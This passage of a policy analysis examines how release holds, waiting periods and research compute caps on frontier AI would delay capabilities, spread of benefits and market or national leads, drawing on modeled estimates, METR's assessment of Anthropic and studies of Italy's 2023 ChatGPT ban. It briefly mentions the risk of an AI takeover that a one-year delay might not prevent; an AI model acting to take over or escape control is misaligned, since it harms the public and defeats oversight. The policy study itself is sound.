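Some of this does not apply to Amodei's proposal. His gate would cover training and internal use as well as deployment, and would require better security, so it addresses at least part of the danger from theft. He also wants a waiting period whether or not anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Westover's doubts about the assessments are harder to answer. If each assessment took as long as METR's four-month review of Anthropic's risk report, the gate would either cause long delays or open before the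 assessors had finished.

Westover would start with limits that don't depend on a safety case, such as a six-month waiting period, or a research budget of either zero or a tenth of the computing power that companies use at the end of 2026. These limits also require a judgment that AI is already dangerous enough to slow everyone down. He considers the Hugging Face hack and recent security failures at AI companies sufficient evidence. Someone who disagrees could fairly object that a cap restricts research just as much even if the models turn out to be safe.

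Some proposals fall in between. IFP, a technology policy think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated research in advance, and encouraging companies to move resources into other work, such as new applications, only after research crosses a threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors caps that rise over time, or taxes with a variable rate, because nobody can predict exactly when a slowdown will be most useful. Westover's measurement problem also applies to IFP's thresholds. Adjustable caps partly avoid it, since a government could start with a mild limit and tighten it as evidence came in.

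In practice, the two sides agree on much. Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles, agrees that the government should be able to block training, and calls the waiting period promising but too short. A waiting period is a sensible place to start while assessors work on better methods, because auditors can check how old a model is more easily than how dangerous it is.

### Who sets the pace, and how slow it should be

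A government that can stop training can misuse that power. The AI Futures Project considers safety cases more open to abuse than compute limits, because an official who wanted to punish a company could pressure the assessors, and their bias would be hard to prove. A compute limit applies the same percentage to everyone, and a secret exemption would leave clearer evidence. The order against Fable 5 makes this a practical concern. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help a company challenge an order, but officials would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

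In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers the objection to self-regulation, writing that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

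Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could go slower without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

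Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so no domestic law could be enough. Larsen and Dean likewise expect that the year gained by their proposed 15% cap would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to arrange something more lasting. If Amodei is right about the time needed, a combination of domestic caps and waiting periods might provide most of it.

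The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks the hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. He warns against assuming that governments will never make an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and efforts on that scale have many precedents. Frontier AI also depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something they can control. Even so, he is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more pessimistic about international agreements.

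## Does a delay of weeks move the capability frontier?

A release delay doesn't immediately change the capability frontier, but it could affect the frontier months later if the company loses something its researchers need. Delays in training or internal use affect research directly, and the AI Futures Project has estimated the size of that effect. The effect of a late launch has to be estimated by combining several smaller effects, which partly offset one another.

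### How a late launch could affect research

A company that launches a model late earns less in the meantime, so it has less to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund computing power in steps, waiting to see what the products of one expansion earn before deciding on the next. A late launch postpones that evidence, so investors may hold back too. Lower spending on chips slows the frontier, but probably not for some time, because a company has usually ordered the chips for its next training runs well in advance.

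Lost sales used to matter much less, because computing got cheaper through general progress in semiconductors, demand from video games, and modest AI products such as translation and speech recognition. The most powerful AI systems contributed little. That began to change as data centers made up a growing share of sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and as more companies sold powerful language models. Even now, a company can hire researchers and find better algorithms without launching anything, so releasing a product three months late does not delay every later advance by three months.

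Suppose a company holds back a new model for nine weeks, about as long as the Mythos hold, and the model would have brought in a fifth of its revenue during that time. The company loses about 3.5% of a year's revenue. If it pays for all its computing power out of revenue, it can afford 3.5% less. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reconstructed how much computing power OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months, about as fast as METR's time horizon did in those years. At that rate, a company with 3.5% less computing power is about 11 days behind schedule. The company would lose less computing power if investors also helped pay for it, but more if the delay made them lose confidence.

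Companies can also train on what customers do with a model. In the example company Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their compute cap, about 2% of all computing power goes to customer requests that later feed into training. During a hold, a company gets no such data from public use of its new model, which slows research slightly. But customers keep producing data with the older models, and any trusted partners produce some with the new one.

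On the other hand, serving fewer customers frees computing power, which can speed up research. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 66% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. If a hold freed a fifth of the computing power used for customers and all of it went to capability research, researchers would have about 6% more. Even if research sped up by the same percentage, the company would gain less than four days over nine weeks. It would gain nothing if it used the chips to serve older models or do safety research. In Gan's economic model, a company's computing power is already committed, so serving fewer customers doesn't affect how many chips it buys later. That assumption is reasonable for a delay of a few weeks, but less so for a year.

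Finally, a hold keeps rivals from using the new model in their own research and from distilling it, which means training their models on its answers. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A release delay has only part of this effect, since thieves can still steal an unreleased model. It also mostly slows companies that are behind, so it moves the frontier only if one of them would otherwise have overtaken the leader or pushed the leader to go faster.

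With these made-up figures, a nine-week hold sets the company back 11 days through lost revenue and saves it up to four days by freeing chips. With other guesses, the hold could speed the company up overall. Unless investors react strongly, though, the hold is likely to shift the frontier by days.

### Estimates for training and internal use

The AI Futures Project makes its estimates with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. In December 2026 Lifland used the model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay and of waiting periods. Gould and Bostock ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence.

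| Restriction | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once by 6 weeks, research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
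| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion, the fastest phase of AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A real rule that covered only much more capable models would have a smaller effect.

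The model measures capability as *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. One of its inputs is how much effective compute an AI must have before it can replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to estimate this, based on METR's time horizons, on AI companies' revenue, and on how much AI already speeds up programmers. They prefer the third, which tracks the extra speed AI gives programmers (0.5 if they work 1.5 times as fast). They estimate how long this extra speed takes to double and extend the trend until AI could do the whole job.

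In the model, research needs both labor and computing power for experiments, and experiments become the tighter limit as AI takes over the labor. The modelers estimated how much research output depends on experiments by asking AI researchers, and a different estimate would change every row of the table.

The model also produced a poor forecast recently. In November, after METR assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They considered several explanations but could not settle on one. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers entirely sometime in 2027. If that happens early in the year, a waiting period that starts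 in January will have little time to delay it.

### Why a 14-day wait can cost more than a six-week delay

In the table, a six-week pause in pretraining delays capability progress by two or three days, while a 14-day waiting period delays it by two to five weeks. The main reason is that the pause happens once, but the waiting period applies to every new model.

Even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would reach later milestones only about six weeks late, because it would resume where it had stopped. Postponing pretraining stops only part of the work, and the January run can use any better algorithms researchers find in the meantime. A loss of two or three days out of 42 means that 5 to 7% of the delay passes through to later milestones.

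Amodei expects Anthropic to recover less than that. He may be thinking of the next model's release date, which would probably slip by close to six weeks. But that model should also be somewhat better than it would have been without the delay, so Anthropic would reach any given level of ability less than six weeks late. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei also calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reason concerns Anthropic's position among its rivals, where six weeks could matter a good deal even if the delay hardly affected the frontier.

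The estimate of two to three days may also be too low, and Lifland thinks it is slightly low. In its usual form, the AI Futures Model multiplies all the computing power a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its newest algorithms, so a better algorithm in effect improves training runs that ended years ago. In the model, a pause in training therefore delays progress very little as long as the algorithms keep improving. In reality, a company has to use computing power on a new run before it benefits from a better algorithm. But even if the estimate were five times too low, the delay would be only 10 to 15 days.

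A waiting period slows research a little every day. Suppose the newest model makes a company's research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the best model from two months earlier makes it 2.5 times as fast. In a 30-day month, researchers who have to use the older model do as much work as they would in 25 days with the newest one. They lose five days a month, or two months a year. Slower research also delays the next model, so the losses compound. The losses also grow if models improve faster, because a two-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. This explains why the delays are longer for later milestones.

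Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but in Gould and Bostock's simulation, the 60-day wait he proposes gains about a third of a year, which is why their title includes the word "only". To gain a year or two, he would need a much longer wait or other restrictions as well.

### Cutting the computing power for research

A research compute cap delays progress more than either measure because researchers need compute every day and can't easily replace it. A modified version of the AI Futures Model simulates a tenfold cut in all the computing power a company uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. Progress slows about sixfold in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the slowdown is about fivefold.

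A tenfold cut in a company's chips slows its progress tenfold at first, because each day adds only a tenth as much training. Progress then recovers somewhat as better algorithms partly make up for the missing chips, so the overall slowdown is less than tenfold. When the company's models reach a given level of ability, it has better algorithms than it would have had at that level without the cut, because it needed them to get there with fewer chips. But it has also used up more of the easy ideas, so the next improvement is harder to find.

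Two quantities determine how this balances out. Let λ be how strongly the output of research depends on computing power. If λ is 0.5, a company with a quarter of the computing power does half as much research. Let β be how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If a company cuts its computing power by a factor of *k* and keeps it there, the eventual slowdown is

*k* to the power (λ + β) / (1 + β).

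If ideas barely get harder to find, β is close to zero and progress slows only by a factor of *k* to the power λ. If they get harder very quickly, better algorithms can't compensate and progress slows by nearly the full factor *k*.

The same formula gives a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate. Their example company would go from 66% to 15% under the cap, a cut by a factor of 4.4. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78, so a 4.4-fold cut would slow progress by a factor of about 3.2. Progress that would have taken five or six months would then take about a year longer. This matches their estimate of a year, although the two results come from closely related models and the 66% is invented.

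Whitfill and colleagues find delays of several years, but from a long slowdown in the growth of computing power rather than a delay of weeks. In their model, a time horizon depends on the computing power for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of computing power for experiments. Both the time horizon and computing power had grown at steady rates since 2019, and from this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

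They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this model, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the trend. To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The expected relationship between training compute and time horizon fitted the 30 data points well, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

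A pretraining delay of six weeks does not change how fast a company adds chips, so on this theory it has little lasting effect. A cap on research would matter much more, because it would reduce the computing power available for both experiments and training.

The theory deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research by doing researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues note that the theory holds only while computing power is the real limit, and recent evidence suggests that this is no longer true at Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts therefore probably underestimate the pace of progress in 2026, though computing power clearly still matters.

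### Catching up when a restriction ends

How long a delay's effect lasts also depends on what a company can accumulate while it waits. If chips, data and ideas build up during a restriction, progress can be unusually fast once the restriction ends. Writers on AI policy call this an *overhang*.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the effect of a brief interruption of research mostly fades. A company that has fallen behind still has easier ideas left to find, so its algorithms improve faster than usual until they are close to where they would have been. The gap shrinks with a half-life of months, as long as computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. The company never catches up completely, but the remaining gap may soon be too small to matter. If its chips also arrive late, the delay caused by the late chips remains.

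What a company can catch up on after a restriction ends depends on the restriction. After a pretraining delay, the new run can immediately use the better algorithms found during those weeks. After a waiting period, researchers can switch to the newest model immediately, but they still haven't done the research they would have done with it earlier. A compute cap slows the discovery of algorithms, so fewer accumulate, but the company keeps its chips and may buy more. It could move all of them from serving customers back to research as soon as the cap ended.

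Progress might then be faster than it was before the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* analyzes this using a critical window, the range of capabilities in which work to reduce the risk does the most good. A pause that ends before the window may add no time inside it, and could even leave less. Suppose a company would have taken six months to get through the window. After a year's pause, it might have enough extra chips to get through in four. The window would open later, but safety researchers would have two fewer months to study the AI systems that matter most.

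This is a risk for any temporary cap, including one meant to buy time for an international agreement. A government could reduce it by raising the cap gradually rather than lifting it all at once. The extra year before the window might still be useful if governments spent it preparing, but the value of a delay depends on when it happens.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Waiting periods slow progress only if new models help researchers, so the estimates depend on how much the models help. The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and studied employee surveys, staffing, training compute, and scores for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

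Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Tasks with clear answers may also be easier to improve on than the messier parts of research.

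Anthropic's figure for code is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Scientific American reports that, by the company's own count, Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa argues that if programmers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means that the other work limits output less strictly than this, or that much of the extra code is worth less. Even if the extra code lets engineers test more ideas, they may not find more good ones.

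Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the overall pace of progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. Capabilities improve because of better algorithms and more training computing power. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must more than double in speed for overall progress to double. It must become three times as fast if the two sources previously contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two-thirds. Because of the uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

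Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra's best guess is that AI now has the same effect as making every researcher at Anthropic about ten times as fast. Staff informally estimate about 12 times.

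This number is much less certain than METR's factor of two because it depends on several more assumptions. If experiments mattered less than Cotra assumes, a smaller speedup of the researchers would produce the same progress. But the number helps explain how AI can do a great deal of a company's research while overall progress only doubles. Taking away the newest model would not make progress ten times slower, because researchers would still have the previous one.

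I think the evidence supports a real acceleration, though not any exact figure. That makes the two-week and four-week estimates for a 14-day wait plausible, but they would be smaller if the speedup were near the low end of METR's range. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If acceleration continues, each day of waiting will mean losing more progress than it does now.

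### What the 2026 holds can show

All the modelled estimates above are for delays in training, research or internal use, not for cases where a company finishes a model, uses it internally and releases it late.

The 2026 holds provide some indirect evidence. The public got its first Mythos-class model 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, in the same year that METR found the company progressing about twice as fast as before. Late releases clearly did not prevent rapid progress, but Anthropic might have progressed even faster without them. METR's data could hardly have revealed a drop from 2.5 times the old rate to 2 times, because the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

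Public models are an even worse guide to the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at them could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including the internal models makes the acceleration clear. A release delay can therefore look like a capability slowdown to outsiders even while the company's research is speeding up.

A better test would compare the scores of a company's internal models before, during and after a hold, and check whether the company changed its spending on chips or moved computing power into research. METR saw internal scores and computing data at Anthropic, so this comparison is possible in principle. The hold on Fable 5 would be a poor test case because the government's order also kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the model. If a hold changes progress by only a few days, the effect would be hard to distinguish from normal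 variation in the pace of research.

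## Does a launch delay slow the spread of benefits?

If a hold hardly affects the frontier, it mainly harms the people who would have used the model sooner. How much they lose depends on three dates. The *availability date* is when a person or organization can first use a model. The *adoption date* is when they start relying on it in their work. The *outcome date* is when that work changes something people care about, such as a company's output or patients' health. A hospital might be able to buy a model in March, start reading scans with it in November and catch more tumors the following year.

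A launch delay always pushes back the date a model becomes available. It pushes back the other two dates only if the hospital was waiting for the model, rather than for staff training, a new records system or a regulator's approval.

### Late launches in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each American launch with the launches in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. They found that 11% of the releases reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

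The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately (11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68). GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially for models trained on personal data, and it affected images, audio and live video more than text. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The UK has similar data protection law but had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any releases, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and nobody could enforce them yet.

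Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. Several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organizations. In June, the American order against Fable 5 cut off Europeans too. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

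The longest wait for a top-ranked model came in 2024, when people in the EU got the web app for Claude 3 Opus 71 days after people in the US. Claude 3 Opus was then the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But EU developers could connect their own software to the model on the same day as US developers. A European company with programmers could therefore start using it immediately, while a teacher who wanted to open it in a browser had to wait or find an app somebody else had built on it.

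These figures are limited because companies do not always explain a late launch, and a company that dislikes a regulation has a motive to blame it. The percentages also count a minor update the same as a major new model, and a model that came a few weeks late the same as one that never came. Because the figures compare launches with those in the United States, they don't count a launch postponed everywhere, which is what most holds now proposed would involve.

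Most importantly, the study measures access to models, not the harm from losing it. The researchers recorded when models launched, but not how many Europeans would have used the missing models or what those people used instead. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) introduces the results as evidence that EU rules are "stalling AI adoption". John Lidiard, one of the researchers, claims only that regulation led companies to delay some releases and withhold others.

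### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Better evidence on harm comes from Italy. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could estimate its effect by taking the change in Italians' work and subtracting the change among people elsewhere who still had access. This method is called difference-in-differences.

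*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The data cover the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Output, meaning new projects and new or proposed changes to code, fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries. For a full-time developer, that is equivalent to losing a little over one working day in four weeks.

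Italian output recovered unevenly during the ban. It was 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, less than 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Estimates for single weeks are noisy, so the drop in the fourth week may not mean much. Overall output returned to its earlier level once access returned. Output from the newest quarter of users fell 15.2% during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

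Some Italians got around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and this would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect of losing access. Bonabi and colleagues found similar results in the first week alone, before many people were likely to have set up a VPN. They also checked whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was still available. Output fell by about 5% in projects written in languages that Copilot supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

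Two other economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), reached a very different result in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. Output here means publishing a finished version of a program, which only about 2.4% of these users did on a given day. Their total activity did not fall measurably. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose.

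The same economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request). Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban. Two possible reasons are that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, and that it distracted them.

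Bonabi and colleagues blame the disagreement on the other study's short time frame. This can't be the whole explanation, because their estimates show the largest drop in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two studies also use different comparison countries and define beginners differently. The researchers also disagree about whether Italians could have switched to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates for both that fall after the ban. Together, the studies suggest that the average developer lost little, but they leave the effect on beginners unsettled.

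The ban also affected financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied 177 analysts and 112 companies. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so that news about the company would affect both groups. The likelihood that the Italian group issued a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group. In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that forecasts became less accurate, and that the effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares also widened, which suggests that some investors became less well informed. Workarounds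 probably helped office workers less than independent programmers, because many company networks do not allow VPNs.

The 2023 paper also reports that shares in the Italian industries most exposed to AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in similar European companies. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction, and the exposed shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation, so the 9% is a poor measure of what a month without ChatGPT cost.

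Much of this doesn't apply to a delayed upgrade. Italians lost a tool they already used, and had to change their habits or look for a way around the ban. *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) found that users worked together to get around it. Someone waiting for a new model still has the old one and doesn't need to change any habits. They also can't use a VPN to reach a model that hasn't launched anywhere, whereas a VPN might have given a European early access to Claude 3 Opus's web app.

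AI tools do far more of a programmer's work now than they did in 2023, so a complete ban today would probably cause a loss much larger than 6.4%. A large upgrade could also be worth more than all of ChatGPT was then, so the Italian figures don't set an upper limit on the harm from a launch delay.

### From written code to software that people use

Even heavy use of a model may not change the final outcome much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives their estimates of the tools' combined effect at each stage of making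 software.

| Stage | Output with the tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since these agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

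Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on its input, and *σ* measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

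This example assumes *θ* is 0.5. If AI doubles the amount of code, the next stage produces 21% more. If AI triples it, the next stage produces 24% more, and even unlimited code would raise the figure only to 26%. An upgrade that moved a team from double to triple would give it 50% more code but add less than 3% to the next stage's output. The programmers would immediately notice a delay in that upgrade, though their customers might not.

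The drop continues after software is released. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them. They also could not observe software that companies build for their own use, where an improvement may help without any public release.

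Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people, organizations and institutions change slowly, which limits how fast AI spreads, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, launching a model a few weeks late will make little difference to a hospital or court that takes years to change its procedures.

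However, the GitHub study also has evidence that availability matters. Adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the measured effects of the tools on developers' work followed the dates of major model launches. Programmers can adopt a tool soon after it becomes available. The study also shows that the benefit shrinks between writing code and releasing software, but this doesn't show that the benefit takes longer to arrive. A late launch would still postpone the smaller benefit.

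### Uses that begin on launch day

Some uses need little besides the model. To search software for security flaws, a company also needs the code, computing power and someone to check the results. During Anthropic's hold on Mythos, Mozilla and the other partners found thousands of flaws within weeks, so a company outside the partner program could have lost searching time about equal to the length of the hold.

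Models have also improved quickly at this kind of work. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, even without counting Mythos. The average gain was almost one percentage point a week, so someone limited to a model from nine weeks earlier would typically have had a success rate about eight points lower.

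Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, though. A delayed release probably delays protection for companies that can quickly repair their own code. But volunteers who maintain open-source software were already struggling to keep up with bug reports during the Mythos hold, so giving more people the model could have added to their backlog.

Research fields also vary in how soon a new model leads to results. A mathematician, or a computer scientist whose experiments run entirely on a computer, can work with the model on the day it launches. A biologist can get ideas for a drug that day, but then has to test them in a laboratory and eventually in patients. The biologist's results come much later, but a launch delay may push them back by as many weeks as the mathematician's.

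Trusted access lets some of these people use the model before launch, but not those the developer would not think to invite, such as a graduate student with an unusual idea.

### When a delay carries through

As the biologist's case shows, a launch delay can do harm even when adoption is slow. The harm depends on whether the slow steps can begin before the model arrives.

Let *A* be the date the model becomes available and *k* the time needed for steps that require it, such as testing it on local patients. Let *R* be the date when the organization has everything else ready, including the budget, data systems and trained staff. The benefit starts on whichever is later, *A* + *k* or *R*. If *R* is earlier, every week of launch delay postpones the benefit by a week. If *R* is later, only the part of the delay that exceeds *R* − (*A* + *k*) postpones the benefit.

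Suppose a hospital can get a model in March and needs three months to test it, but cannot use it until a new records system is working in December. Testing would finish six months before then, so a three-month launch delay would not make patients wait any longer, while an eight-month delay would make them wait two more months. If the hospital instead has to run a two-year trial of that particular model, and everything else is ready, a three-month launch delay makes the benefit three months late.

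| User | What a three-month launch delay does to the benefit |
|---|---|
| A company ready to search its own code for flaws | Postpones it by three months |
| A hospital with six months of slack | Nothing |
| A hospital that must first run a two-year trial of the model | Postpones it by three months |
| An office that chooses its software once a year | Usually nothing, but about one time in four it postpones the benefit by a year |
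| A firm that plans to skip this model and adopt the next one | Nothing, if the next model launches on time |

When offices decide once a year whether to adopt new models, a three-month launch delay has about a one-in-four chance of making a model miss a given office's decision. Most offices lose no time, but about a quarter lose a whole year, so the average loss across many offices is still three months.

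A launch delay may have little effect on an organization that is behind in its preparations, but the effect grows as the organization catches up. Staff can learn to work with AI on an older model, and managers can sort out data access and rules for checking its answers. A company that has done all this may be able to switch to the new model in an afternoon. As more organizations reach that point, less of each launch delay will overlap with other preparations, so more of it will delay the benefits to people.

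The same calculation applies when a company postpones training, except that organizations with trusted access also have to wait. The next model may be late too, which would delay a firm that planned to skip a generation.

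## Does a launch delay change who leads?

Some customers won't wait for a delayed model and will buy a rival's instead, so a delay can make a company lose its *market* lead, measured by share of users or revenue. The *capability* lead among American companies belongs to whichever company has the best model, released or not. The *national* lead is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one.

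Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for nine weeks and a German bank takes its business to OpenAI. Anthropic has lost a customer, but its engineers still have the better model, and the US position against China is the same. If the bank switches to a Chinese model instead, American companies have lost a customer but no capability. Now suppose Anthropic postpones training. The bank notices nothing for months, but OpenAI may pull ahead in capability. The US lead over China shrinks only if OpenAI and the other American companies were well behind Anthropic.

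A law that delays every American company works differently from a delay that one company chooses:

| Delay | Market | Capability among US companies | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company holds back a launch | Rivals may win its customers | Little change | Little change, or slightly larger if China has less to copy |
| All US companies must hold launches for the same time | Order unchanged at home; foreign suppliers may gain | Little change | The same |
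| One company postpones training | Little change until its next launch is late | It loses ground | Shrinks only if it was well ahead of other US companies |
| All US companies must limit research | Little change at first | Order probably unchanged | Shrinks, unless China slows down too |

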